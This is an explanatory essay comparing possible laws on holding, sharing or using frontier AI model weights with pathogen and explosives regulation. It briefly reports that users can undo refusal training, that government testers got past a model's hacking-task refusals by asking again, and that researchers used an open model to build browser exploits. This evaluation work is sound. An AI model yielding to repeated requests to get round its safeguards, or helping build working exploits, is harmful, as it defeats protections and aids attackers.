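# Regulating Frontier Model Weights by Possession, Transfer or Use: What Dangerous Goods Law Shows

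## What are model weights, and what can a law about them control?

Model weights are the numbers that determine how an artificial intelligence model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. A developer finds these numbers by training the model, which takes very large computers for the most capable systems. The weights are stored as a file, and anyone who has that file, a small amount of code and enough hardware can run the model, whether or not the developer approves.

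Some models can help with harmful work, such as breaking into computer networks, so governments have begun to ask who should have the models' weights. They have asked the same about dynamite, drug ingredients, guns and radioactive material. Laws on such things control who has them, how they pass from one person to another, or what people do with them. In 2025 and 2026 governments applied the same kinds of control to AI, with a British offence of possessing certain image generators and a US export directive of June 2026 aimed at two frontier models (those at or near the highest level of capability at the time).

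### How training produces weights, and what they do

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that each have a number in a fixed vocabulary. To answer a question, a computer turns the question's tokens into lists of numbers and combines these with the weights, by multiplication and addition, through many layers. The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The computer picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation to choose the next.

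Training runs the same calculation on text whose continuation the developer already knows. The weights start out more or less random, so the first predictions are useless. The training code measures the error, works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower it, and adjusts the weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In symbols, each weight *w* becomes *w* − η·∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the error and η is a small step size. Large models go through trillions of tokens this way. This process sets the individual values, which nobody could pick by hand.

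The information page for Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2026, lists 2.8 trillion parameters (for practical purposes, another word for weights), of which about 104 billion are used to compute any one token. Moonshot stores most of the weights at four bits, or half a byte, each, so the file is roughly 1.4 terabytes. A single consumer drive can hold it, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in a little over three hours.

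Training a model takes far more computing than copying its weights. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Running a model takes less computing than training it but more than copying it. For Kimi K3, Dell lists as compatible a server with Nvidia's data-centre chips, which few households own but many companies can rent. The hardware barrier also drops with time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched frontier performance within a year.

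Weights and source code are both files, but only source code is written and readable by people. An AI system needs both training code, which produces the weights, and inference code, which defines the model's structure and applies the weights to a user's input. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) compares that structure to a building's blueprint and the weights to the furniture, which determines how people use the rooms. The comparison slightly understates the importance of the weights, because they contain what the model learned in training, and someone who has them lacks only a comparatively small program to run them.

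A model's answers are text, images or software that a computer calculates using the weights, but they do not contain the weights. Answers can still be used to train another model, a practice known as distillation. DeepSeek's licence for its R1 model, which Nobel and colleagues quote, expressly allows distillation.

Users can also alter the weights file, which matters to anyone drafting a law. A 2024 report on open models by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, described the usual alterations. Users can fine-tune a model (train it further on new data), quantize it (store the numbers less precisely), prune it (remove some of the numbers) or merge it with another model. All of these take far less skill and computing power than training from scratch. A quantized copy may behave much like the original even though nearly every number differs, so a law that names a particular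 model has to specify which altered versions it covers.

### Who can get at the weights

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download, while the developer of a closed model keeps them private. Most people use closed models through hosted access, which means they send requests to a computer that the developer runs and receive answers, but not the weights. They send these requests through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which is a channel for requests from other software.

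Some arrangements fall between closed and fully open weights. Meta published the weights of its Llama models under a licence that limits their use, whereas DeepSeek released R1 on permissive terms. A developer can also give weights only to vetted researchers, or release parts of a system in stages to find problems before widening access, as NTIA noted. Open-weight models can also be hosted, and many people use them without ever downloading the weights. Epoch AI's data include tests of two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7, through the outside hosting companies Fireworks and Together.

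A model can move from one form of release to another within two weeks. Moonshot began selling hosted access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the full weights by 4 November, as quoted in Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). TechNode reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) that the weights were on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, by 5 November.

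A developer who hosts a model can watch for misuse, ban a user, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 study from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that publishing the weights permanently ends all of these options. Hugging Face can take a file down, but people who already have it can pass it on. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central party to send a takedown request to. The main safeguard that survives publication is training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and users who hold the weights can often undo it. AISI's testers got past the occasional refusals of hacking tasks by DeepSeek's V4-Pro without undoing this training, by asking again a few times.

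Open weights also have benefits. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient data to anyone, a firm can adapt the model to its own work, and no supplier can change or discontinue it. Some safety research also requires access to the weights, including some of AISI's research.

### How far open weights trail the frontier

The best published weights are now a few months behind the best closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag as the time open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Ergo, an open-weight model Amazon had released two days earlier. Epoch AI, using its own index of many benchmarks, found an average lag of four months over the first part of 2026.

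Scores give a less settled picture than dates, because the gap between open and closed models depends heavily on the test. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, changed its index in October so that 60% of it rests on private questions or held-out answers. After the change, the gap between the best closed model and Kimi K3.1 Pro grew from 3 points to 12 (58 against 46). The best model whose weights were already public scored 32. Amazon (2026) reported a similar contrast between DeepSWE, a common coding benchmark, and tasks from its own businesses, which it had kept out of Ergo's training data. Ergo scored 74.2 on DeepSWE, against 71.3 for Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5. On Amazon's own tasks, Ergo scored 65.4 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.3. Open-weight models probably compare less well with closed ones on unfamiliar work than on familiar public tests.

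Officials have measured hacking ability more closely than any other capability. AISI found that two open-weight models of 2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. One AISI test is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released in November 2025. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but well short of the best closed US models. In October, Epoch AI measured GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, at six to seven months behind.

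Even a model that far behind can do damage. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that had been published but not yet shipped to users. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without the safeguards.

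### Possession, transfer and use

A possession rule forbids having a thing, or allows only licensed or registered holders to have it. A transfer rule sets conditions on selling, giving, publishing, importing or exporting it. A use rule punishes or regulates what people do with the thing, but leaves them free to possess and transfer it. Real statutes mix the three and add exceptions, but the plain forms differ in who owes the duty, when it arises and what evidence a court needs.

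| Rule | Who bears the duty | What triggers it | What a prosecutor must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possession | Anyone who has the thing | Having it, for as long as that lasts | The defendant had it, knew it, and lacked permission |
| Transfer | Whoever hands it over, and often whoever receives it | Each handover | The handover took place and a legal condition went unmet |
| Use | Whoever acts with it | The forbidden act | The defendant did the act, with the state of mind the offence requires |

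The possession offence in the first row requires no victim and no plan to hurt anyone. Some possession offences also require a purpose, such as an intent to endanger life, which the prosecutor must then prove. Why a legislature would intervene so early is a separate question from how the rule works.

Possession and transfer rules also vary in strictness. A prohibition bars everyone from having or passing on the thing, with narrow exceptions such as the police. Licensing requires approval beforehand from an authority, which examines each applicant and can refuse. Registration requires people only to tell the authority what they have or what they sold. A state can apply any of these to possession, transfer or both. It might license gun owners and only register sales, or license dealers and leave ownership unregulated. For weights, a law could ban holding a given model, require a licence to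 export one, or require anyone publishing one to notify a regulator first.

When the law lets some people have a dangerous item, it usually also imposes a custody duty, which requires them to store the item, guard it and account for it. The duty is meant to prevent diversion, which happens when a lawfully held item passes to someone who is not allowed to have it. A holder with a valid licence can still breach the duty, for example by leaving a storage cabinet unlocked.

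### A rifle and a weight file

Under a possession rule with licensing, the manufacturer of a hunting rifle needs a licence for the rifles in its factory, the shop for those on its racks, and the hunter for the one at home. A friend who borrows the hunter's rifle for a day's shooting needs permission for that day, unless the statute exempts loans. If the law also imposes a custody duty, the hunter must lock the rifle up and report its theft.

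If the law regulates only transfers, the manufacturer must check that the shop is allowed to buy the rifle, and the shop must check the hunter and perhaps record the sale. The hunter has no duties while the rifle stays at home, but if the rule covers private gifts, the hunter has the same duties as the shop when giving the rifle to a nephew. The friend has no duties when firing it, though borrowing it may count as a transfer.

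Under a use rule, the manufacturer and the shop have no duties as long as they do not knowingly help in a crime. The hunter may keep the rifle without telling anyone. Whoever uses it must not poach, threaten people or shoot across a road.

If the item is a file of weights instead of a rifle, the maker is the developer, the nearest thing to a seller is a site such as Hugging Face, the holder is someone who has downloaded the file, and the user is whoever sends the model requests.

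If a possession rule covers the partly trained versions that developers save during training, it applies to the developer even before training ends. A site that hosts the weights needs a licence for the copy on its servers, and anyone who downloads them needs one for the copy at home, including backups. A user who runs the model on their own machine is also a holder, but someone who only types requests into a friend's machine is not. To convict a holder, a prosecutor has to show that the file is the model the law covers, or a close enough descendant of it, and that the defendant knew what it was. A custody duty would require holders to restrict which staff can reach the file, encrypt it and log copies. Stocktaking can reveal that a rifle has been stolen, but it helps much less with weights because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place.

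Under a transfer rule, the developer must meet the legal condition before publishing. Publication has no single buyer to check, so the hosting site would have to carry out any checks on recipients, which it could do by requiring downloaders to identify themselves. The rule doesn't apply to people who only run the model, or to downloaders until they share the file. BitTorrent users can share it without separately deciding to, because the software normally uploads pieces to others while it downloads.

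Under a use rule, the developer may publish the weights, the site may distribute them and the downloader may keep them, but the user must not use the model for prohibited purposes, such as breaking into a network. The prosecutor has to prove the break-in and connect it to the defendant. If the definition of the offence includes using the model, the prosecutor also has to prove that the weights played a part.

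### Why hosted access fits none of them neatly

Using a rifle requires possessing it, but customers can use a hosted model without having a copy of its weights. A possession rule therefore applies to the company that runs the model but not to its customers, who may number in the millions. A rule on transferring weights doesn't cover hosted access at all, because the file never moves. A legislature could define "transfer" to include access to a service, but it would then be regulating something closer to telephone service than to a sale.

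A use rule comes closest to covering access to a hosted model, since the customer does use the model. But the company runs it on its own computers, and can see the request and refuse it. A law could put duties on the customer, the company or both. A duty on the company to screen its customers or monitor their requests would no longer be a plain use rule.

Rented computers make possession, transfer and use even harder to tell apart. A customer may load downloaded weights onto a cloud company's machine, in which case the customer controls the file but the cloud company owns the disk that stores it. Some developers of closed models also let customers fine-tune them through an API. The customer supplies the data and pays for a model no other customer has, but the developer keeps the altered weights.

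## Why would a law punish having a thing before anyone is hurt?

Accident law mostly applies only after someone has caused harm. A driver who dents a parked car, for example, has to pay for the repair. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1983) identified four factors that determine when lawsuits after the event work better than safety rules beforehand: whether the government or private parties know more about the risk, whether the people who cause harm could pay for it, whether anyone would sue them, and how much each system costs to run.

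Letting victims sue after an injury usually leaves safety decisions to people who know the risks better, and it costs less than regulating beforehand. A hotel manager knows more than a regulator about how much firewood the basement can safely hold, and courts deal with only the small share of dangerous behaviour that injures someone. Regulating beforehand makes more sense when the people creating the danger have nothing to lose or can't be identified by their victims, because the threat of a lawsuit doesn't deter them. A state can also combine regulation with lawsuits, which Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found generally better than using either alone.

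Shavell extended the comparison to criminal law in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (1993) and gave worked examples in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003). The state can prevent an act, respond to the act whether or not it hurt anyone, or respond only after harm occurs. To protect a reservoir, for example, it can fence off the water, fine anyone it catches dumping waste, or make the polluter pay once people fall ill.

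A possession offence punishes one act to prevent a later one. Shavell thought the right moment to intervene depends largely on what officials know. If they can't tell whether a person carrying a gun will ever threaten anyone, it may be best to allow carrying and punish only brandishing. Yet he also thought it reasonable to punish people for carrying some concealed weapons, because the expected harm is high, but not for carrying a pocket knife. So on his theory, the case for punishing possession varies from one thing to another, and depends largely on how bad the worst use is and how much having the thing reveals about what the holder will do.

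### Why the threat of later punishment can fail

Shavell gives the example of an act that is worth 50 to the person who does it but has a one-in-ten chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, twice the benefit, so the act is undesirable. If the person pays only when harm occurs, the threat deters them only if they have at least 500 to lose, because a one-in-ten chance of losing 500 is an expected loss of 50, equal to the benefit. But a fine of 100 that is certain to be imposed for the act itself deters anyone with assets of 50 or more.

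The example depends on the fine being certain. If inspectors catch only one offender in ten, the person again needs 500 in assets before a fine can deter them, and punishing possession early has no advantage over waiting for harm. A ban on something easy to hide will therefore deter less than in Shavell's example.

Prison lets the state punish people who have no money, but it doesn't deter those who expect to avoid being caught. In *The Threat of Bioterrorism in America* (1999), the record of a House Committee on Commerce hearing on dangerous pathogens, Congressman Richard Burr warned that investigators might never learn who had carried out a biological attack.

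Other attackers don't care about punishment, for example because they expect to die. A possession offence won't deter them either, but it lets the police arrest them and seize the material without first proving a plot, if the police find it in time.

### What a licence has to achieve

An invented example shows how much a licensing scheme must reduce risk to be worth its cost. Suppose some material creates a 2% chance each year of an incident that does £1 billion of harm. The expected harm is 0.02 × £1 billion, or £20 million a year. If 100,000 people hold the material and licensing costs £50 per person a year, the scheme costs £5 million a year. It is worth that cost only if it cuts the risk by more than a quarter, from 2% to below 1.5%.

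That is harder because some of the risk comes from people who will never apply for a licence, and because some of the people the scheme blocks will turn to a substitute that the law doesn't control (displacement). Let *r* be the share of the risk that licensing removes among people it reaches, *u* the share of all risk that comes from people it doesn't reach, and *d* the share of the prevented harm that returns through substitutes. The overall cut in risk is then *r*(1 − *u*)(1 − *d*).

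| Assumptions | Cut in risk | Harm avoided per year | Net result after £5 million cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing removes half the risk, everyone applies, no substitutes | 50% | £10 million | £5 million gain |
| As above, but 40% of the risk comes from people who never apply | 30% | £6 million | £1 million gain |
| As above, and a third of the prevented harm returns through substitutes | 20% | £4 million | £1 million loss |

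If people who never apply account for three quarters of the risk, even a scheme that removed all the risk from applicants would only break even. That is a real worry, since the most dangerous holders are presumably the least likely to apply. But a licensing law usually makes unlicensed possession a crime, so the police can act against any unlicensed holders they find. The £50 doesn't include the cost of finding them or the value of lawful work that people give up to avoid the paperwork. If that lost work came to another £50 per holder, the scheme would have to halve the risk to pay for itself.

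Governments seldom have the data for this calculation. The Home Office's *Possession offence draft impact assessment (accessible)* (2022) examined proposed offences in England and Wales of having or supplying articles for serious crime, such as sophisticated encrypted phones, pill presses and templates for 3D-printed gun parts. Officials estimated the cost at £85.3 million over ten years, nearly all of it for police and prisons, but lacked the data to estimate the benefits. There is even less data on rare catastrophes, and a break-even point like the 25% above may be the most that anyone can credibly calculate.

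### How the United States came to control who has pathogens

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a one-time member of the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a culture company in Maryland. The company became suspicious when he phoned to ask about them, and investigators eventually recovered the vials from the glove compartment of his car. Burnham, the FBI's head of domestic terrorism, told Congress that Harris had broken no law by having plague or by keeping it there (*Threat of Bioterrorism in America*, 1999). Prosecutors instead charged him with wire fraud for fraudulently using a laboratory registration number in his order. He pleaded guilty and received 18 months' probation (*Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case*, The Spokesman-Review).

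Since 1990 U.S. law had made it a crime to possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, but prosecutors had to prove that purpose. Burnham described how hard this was in the case of Thomas Leahy, whose basement laboratory appeared to have produced ricin, a poison from castor beans. Leahy pleaded guilty only after prosecutors added a charge about a different poison, which he had mixed with a solvent and put in a spray bottle. Four members of an anti-government group who had made ricin were convicted because the FBI had discovered their plan to smear it on a US marshal's car door handles. Without evidence of the plan, Burnham said, their possession of ricin would not have been a federal crime.

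Harris's mail order prompted Congress to act in 1996, according to *Bioterrorism*, an official history by the Federal Select Agent Program. The new statute led to a transfer rule that, from April 1997, required laboratories to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) before sending or receiving listed agents. The rule dealt with purchases like Harris's, but not with people who already had an agent, grew one from a natural source or got one quietly from a colleague. Fred Upton, who chaired the House Committee on Commerce hearing, pointed out that officials could hardly prove a violation unless they caught someone sending or receiving an agent. Only about 120 facilities had registered, when 200 to 300 were expected to. Upton suspected widespread non-compliance, though the estimate may have been too high.

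By then the Clinton administration was proposing to make unauthorised possession a crime. At the hearing, Congressman Bart Stupak objected that laboratories might drop vaccine work if they had to meet the security standards of nuclear weapons sites. He added that the people who had committed crimes with these agents were laboratory staff trying to infect personal enemies. A licensing rule does little to stop a criminal who already qualifies for a licence, so *r* in the sum above would be lower. Many scientists still accepted some control. The American Society for Microbiology told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2001) that since 1999 it had supported registering all facilities that held the listed agents.

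Congress changed the law only after an attack. In October 2001 someone posted four letters containing anthrax, which made 22 people ill and killed five of them. Later that month Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which made it a crime to possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity "not reasonably justified" by research, protection or another peaceful purpose. The offence carries a maximum sentence of ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Biological and Chemical Weapons* (2004), and doesn't cover agents still in their natural environment. The Act also barred certain people, including those with serious criminal convictions, from having listed agents at all.

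A second statute, in 2002, required holders to notify the government and officials to write rules on possession, use and transfer. The Federal Register's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2005) records these requirements for plant and animal diseases, and parallel rules covered human diseases. The rules took effect in February 2003. Prosecutors still used older charges as well. That year a grand jury indicted the Texas plague researcher Thomas Butler on 15 counts, including smuggling and lying to federal agents. None was for breaking the new rules, according to The Scientist's *Of Cuffs and Custodians*.

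### What possession offences do to harmless people

The law professor Markus Dubber argued in *Policing Possession* (2001) that American police used possession offences much as they had once used vagrancy laws, to remove people they considered undesirable. New York had 153 such offences, covering drugs, guns, stolen goods, graffiti tools and much else. In 1998 they accounted for 106,565 arrests, or 17.9% of all arrests in the state. Only 295 of these cases reached a verdict, 129 of them acquittals, yet 33,219 of the people arrested went to prison or jail. So nearly all the convictions came from guilty pleas, without a trial to test the evidence.

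Dubber thought possession offences spread because they are easy to detect and prove. Police who search someone for any reason may find something illegal to possess. New York law also let prosecutors presume, from a person's presence in a car or room with drugs, that the person knowingly possessed them. In Dubber's view, such laws treat the danger of an object as if it were a trait of whoever is near it. His figures don't measure how much harm the arrests prevented. Forbidden files are closer to his examples than plague is, because a search of a laptop for any reason could turn them up, while police are unlikely to find plague in a street search.

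Some criminal-law theorists also object that possession offences are unfair. They argue that the holder has hurt nobody and that any harm depends on a later choice, perhaps by someone else, so a conviction punishes the holder for a decision nobody has yet made. English courts have even held that people can be guilty of having a prohibited gun when they believed it was a permitted antique. These critics would keep offences that require proof of a further intent and those that punish a failure to safeguard a dangerous object. Their test would allow custody duties but not the 2001 pathogen offence. But proof of intent can be hard to find, as it was for prosecutors in Leahy's case.

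A common reply is that careful drafting can protect harmless holders, and that requiring a licence is the best way to do it. Someone who ignores a duty to apply has already done something wrong, whatever they might do later. But licensing works only if holders know they must apply and harmless applicants can get a licence at a reasonable price. It also moves some discretion from the police to licensing officials, who at least have to decide on a written application.

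Knowledge requirements protect a courier or flatmate who does not know what is in the box, unless the legislature presumes knowledge, as New York did. The Home Office considered two versions of its offences. One covered a short list of articles and required only reasonable grounds for suspicion, so some people who had suspected nothing could be convicted. The other covered any article, including computer programs, but required the defendant to have actually suspected a criminal use.

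How well a purpose defence protects someone depends on who has to prove the purpose. British explosives law puts that burden on the holder, while the US pathogen offence requires prosecutors to prove that there was no peaceful purpose. Even the American version can lead to charges against harmless people. The first person charged under it was Tomas Foral, a 26-year-old graduate student at the University of Connecticut. While emptying a broken freezer, he moved two samples from a cow that had caught anthrax nearly 35 years earlier into a working one and then forgot about them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In the Lab, Suspicion Spreads*. But CBS News' *Anthrax In Campus Lab* says someone had reportedly told him to destroy them. The FBI said the samples would have needed further processing to become infectious.

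A knowledge requirement gave Foral little protection if he knew what he was moving, and a purpose defence gave him little because he had no particular purpose. Prosecutors agreed not to pursue the case if he completed a diversion programme (a supervised alternative to trial), so he depended on the official discretion that Dubber distrusts. Any possession offence for AI files, including Britain's for certain image generators, raises the same question about people who never got round to deleting old downloads.

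## How did explosives law come to control who may hold explosives?

British explosives law began as a response to accidents. In 1874 a barge blew up on the Regent's Canal in London, and Parliament responded with the Explosives Act 1875. The Home Secretary licensed factories and large stores, local authorities dealt with premises that kept small quantities, and a new inspectorate enforced the rules, according to The National Archives' *Records of the Home Office, Explosives Inspectorate*.

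The *Explosives Act 1875* mostly regulated places. It allowed people to make gunpowder only in lawful factories and store it only in factories, licensed stores and registered premises, and it set similar rules for other explosives. But private individuals could make a little gunpowder for a chemical experiment, or keep up to 30 pounds for their own use. Anyone who kept gunpowder unlawfully could lose it and be fined up to two shillings per pound of powder, or £10 for 100 pounds.

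By 1883 Irish republicans were bombing British cities, and police had just caught a man making nitroglycerine in Birmingham. The Home Secretary, Sir William Harcourt, told the Commons that the 1875 Act dealt with careless people and did little against criminals. Any private person could keep 15 pounds of dynamite, he said, according to Hansard, the parliamentary record. Local authorities could not refuse to register anyone, however unfit. If the Birmingham suspect were released, he could demand the right to keep 60 pounds of dynamite. An 1861 Act punished possession of explosives, but prosecutors had to prove intent to commit a serious crime, and the maximum sentence was two years.

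### How section 4 works

Harcourt's bill, the *Explosive Substances Act 1883*, passed both Houses on 9 April 1883. It raised the maximum sentence to 20 years for possessing explosives with a proven intent to endanger life or seriously damage property. Section 4 covered people whose intent prosecutors could not prove. Its maximum sentence was 14 years at first and is now life.

A section 4 case has two stages. The prosecution must first prove that the defendant made or knowingly had an explosive substance in circumstances that create a reasonable suspicion that it was not for a lawful object (purpose). The defendant must then show that a lawful object was more likely than not. A defendant who proves only that no crime was planned will still be convicted, because the Act requires proof of an actual lawful purpose.

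Harcourt said this was nothing new, since the law already made people found at night with a picklock explain themselves. He also extended the Act to the materials for making explosives, because otherwise a bomber could keep the ingredients in separate rooms and the police could not act until he mixed them. The Marquess of Salisbury, who led the opposition in the Lords, objected that these materials included ordinary goods used by photographers and other trades. He would have accepted a temporary law, but not a permanent one made in a panic. According to Hansard, the Lord Chancellor replied that the substances would still be dangerous after this conspiracy had ended. To protect innocent people, the Act required the Attorney General's consent to every prosecution and let defendants testify in their own defence, which the ordinary law did not then allow.

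The government also began to require anyone who wanted to keep dynamite to first get a free certificate from the police or magistrates that they were a proper person to have it. The new orders did not cover gunpowder, which had its own statutory rules, and a gunpowder maker sent out a circular to point this out. When the MP Joseph Cowen asked whether criminals had bought dynamite from dealers, Harcourt answered that nobody knew, and that this was the fault of the old law (Hansard, May 1883).

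The bombings continued in February 1884, when one bomb exploded at Victoria Station and another was found unexploded at Charing Cross, according to Berfrois' *Her Majesty’s Inspector of Explosives and the Dynamite Rascals*. The dynamite was an American brand, so British certificates could do little to keep it from the bombers.

### Is curiosity a lawful object?

Section 4 depends heavily on what counts as a "lawful object". In 2018 police searched the home of Chez Copeland, a young man in Coventry with no convictions, and found no more than about ten grams of a sensitive explosive that he had made in a garden shed. He had been diagnosed with autism as a child, and said he was obsessed with military matters and wanted to learn how explosives worked. He had set off several small explosions in the garden. The trial judge ruled that experiment and self-education could not be a lawful object,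 which would have prevented him from putting that defence to a jury.

In *R v Copeland* (2020), the UK Supreme Court reversed that ruling by three to two. Lord Sales, for the majority, reasoned that a purpose is lawful unless statute or common law forbids it, and that the 1875 Act had expressly provided for private experiments. He relied on earlier cases in which courts had accepted self-defence as a lawful object, even though the defendants, who had armed themselves against attack, couldn't say exactly how they would use their weapons. According to the court's summary, the two dissenting justices thought a defendant should have to describe the intended use in enough detail to show it was lawful. In their view, "experimentation" explained Copeland's interest in explosives but left open whether he would use them safely.

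Copeland never had to put his defence to a jury. The Independent reported that prosecutors offered no evidence on the more serious charges, and that he admitted having a stun gun and acquiring an explosive without a certificate. He could be guilty of the certificate offence because Britain now has a separate licensing system, under regulations made in 2014. Breaking its rules does not by itself make a person's purpose unlawful.

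Seven months later, the Court of Appeal said in *Flint & Anor, R v* (2020) that the defence does not cover experiments that put other people or their property at risk. It upheld the conviction of Anthony Holmes, who had made explosives at home for what he called entertainment. The trial judge had wrongly told the jury that Holmes could have no lawful object without a licence. But the appeal judges were confident that he would have been convicted anyway, because a neighbour had logged nine bangs in ten days and Holmes had broken windows. If Parliament wrote a law on model weights in the same form, someone who had downloaded a dangerous model out of curiosity could raise the same defence, and the outcome would probably depend on what they had done with the model.

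### From wartime licences to a permit for every buyer

The United States first licensed explosives nationally in October 1917, six months after it entered the First World War. Anyone who made, sold, bought or possessed them needed a licence under a scheme run by the Bureau of Mines, although workers could use explosives that a licensed foreman handed out. The law applied only in wartime, so it went dormant after the war and came back into force in the Second World War. In peacetime, the federal government largely left the states to make their own rules.

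Congress created a permanent federal system in 1970, after a wave of political bombings. That March, three members of the Weather Underground, a far-left group, died when a bomb they were making from shop-bought dynamite exploded in a New York house. The 1970 Act repealed the wartime law and required manufacturers, importers and dealers to hold licences. Buyers needed a federal permit to buy across state lines, but to buy from a dealer in their own state they only had to show identification and fill in a form. The Act relied on dealers to turn away people barred from buying, such as those with serious criminal convictions.

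The Safe Explosives Act 2002 closed that gap. Since May 2003 every buyer has needed a permit, including one who never leaves the state. Occasional users can apply for a limited permit for six purchases a year in their home state. The Act also barred more groups from having explosives, including most foreign nationals, and required background checks on both the people who run the business and the employees who handle explosives. Its main effect was to replace a transfer rule, which dealers enforced at the counter, with something close to licensed possession.

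Permit holders and licensees also have custody duties:

- They must keep explosives in locked magazines, which are stores built to resist theft and fire, and check them at least every seven days.
- They must record what they receive, use and sell, so that officials can compare the records with the stock.
- They must report a theft or loss within 24 hours of discovering it, to local police and to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the agency that runs the system, as ATF's *Explosives Theft/ Loss* explains.

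The records also let ATF trace explosives from the manufacturer to the buyer, a service described in ATF's *U.S. Bomb Data Center*.

The background checks started badly. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives’ Implementation* (2005) found no record that ATF had asked the FBI to check 9% of the employees who applied, and ATF had made no final decision on 31%. ATF had also failed to act in more than half of the 1,157 cases in which the FBI had reported information that might disqualify the applicant. A later review by the same office concluded that ATF had generally carried out the inspections the Act required between 2006 and 2011, but ATF's records were too inconsistent to show exactly how many met the Act's requirements.

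### Thefts, losses and what bombers use

American companies and government bodies used more than 5.5 billion pounds of explosives a year in the mid-2000s, according to *Thefts of Explosives from State and Local Government Storage Facilities Are Few* (2005), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Reported thefts are rare by comparison. GAO counted 205 nationwide between January 2002 and February 2005, about 65 a year. ATF's *2024 Explosives Incident Report* lists 21 thefts from federal licensees, and its *2025 Explosives Incident Report* lists six.

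The decline in thefts is probably real, but the older count may include thefts from holders without a federal licence, and some thefts are never recorded in the database. GAO found evidence of five thefts from state and local government storage sites, one of which was missing from ATF's records. The armed forces don't have to report thefts to ATF.

Losses are far more common than thefts, with 134 reported in 2024 and 114 in 2025. The usual explanations are bad paperwork and charges that crews could not recover after a misfire. Some losses could be undetected thefts. Holders had recovered all the missing material in only 12 of the 120 thefts and losses reported in 2025.

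ATF counted 254 bombings in 2025, but its figures don't show what share of them used commercial explosives. Its closest data list the main explosive material in a smaller set of explosions, some of them accidents.

| Main material | 2025 | 2021–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks and other pyrotechnics | 74 | 362 |
| Commercial propellants | 10 | 45 |
| Binary explosives (sold as two separate parts) | 5 | 27 |
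| Dynamite and other blasting products | 1 | 11 |
| Home-made explosives | 14 | 86 |
| Other known materials, such as gas and military items | 24 | 130 |
| Unknown | 67 | 415 |
| **Total** | **195** | **1,076** |

Commercial products, including one case of ammunition, account for 91 (71%) of the 128 explosions in 2025 with a known material. Without fireworks, the share drops to 13%. Dynamite appears only twice in five years, although police and bomb squads still recover it about 90 times a year. The data are patchy because state and local agencies report voluntarily. Arizona accounts for 91 of the 254 bombings in 2025 and New York for seven, a gap that probably reflects differences in reporting more than differences in the number of bombings.

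ATF's list has no separate entry for black powder, the modern name for gunpowder, though the propellants may include some. Federal law has treated black powder leniently since 1970. Buyers need no permit for up to 50 pounds of it if it is commercially made and they intend to use it only for sport, recreation or cultural events with antique guns. The original limit was five pounds, and Congress raised it in the mid-1970s. Smokeless powder, which shooters load into modern ammunition, is exempt too. Both powders have long been common in American pipe bombs, and the exemptions let bombers buy them from a lawful source without a background check. ATF's figures don't show how many bombers do so today.

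### Did the controls stop bombers or send them elsewhere?

Dynamite was a standard material for American bombers around 1970, but it is now almost absent from ATF's list of bombing materials. Locked magazines, stock checks and permits are a plausible reason, since they make blasting explosives harder to steal or to buy under a false name. But political violence was unusually high when the decline began, and the mining industry has also replaced much of its dynamite with other products. The official figures don't separate the effects of these causes.

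The evidence for displacement is weaker than it looks. Home-made explosives outnumber blasting products by almost eight to one over the five years, which would fit with bombers having switched. But the Birmingham suspect was making nitroglycerine before Britain required certificates for dynamite, so some bombers would have made their own anyway. The largest group in ATF's list used fireworks, and many of them may never have wanted anything stronger. If the controls pushed others from dynamite to fireworks, they probably saved lives even though the attacks still happened.

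The 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people, shows how little controls on who may hold explosives help against a determined group. The bombers made their main charge themselves and stole other explosives from a quarry. Governments later tried to prevent people from making their own explosives by controlling the ingredients.

### Making explosives easier to find and trace

In 1988 a bomb made with plastic explosive destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in Scotland and killed 270 people. Airport equipment at the time was poor at detecting such explosives because they give off very little vapour. A treaty signed in Montreal in 1991 therefore requires member states to ban the manufacture of plastic explosives that lack a marker, a chemical that dogs and machines can detect. States must also stop unmarked explosives from crossing their borders. They had three years to use up,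 mark or destroy most civilian stocks, and 15 years for military and police stocks. The treaty took effect in 1998, and more than 150 states have joined. The treaty suits a product that few factories make, but it does nothing about home-made explosives or old stock that governments never find.

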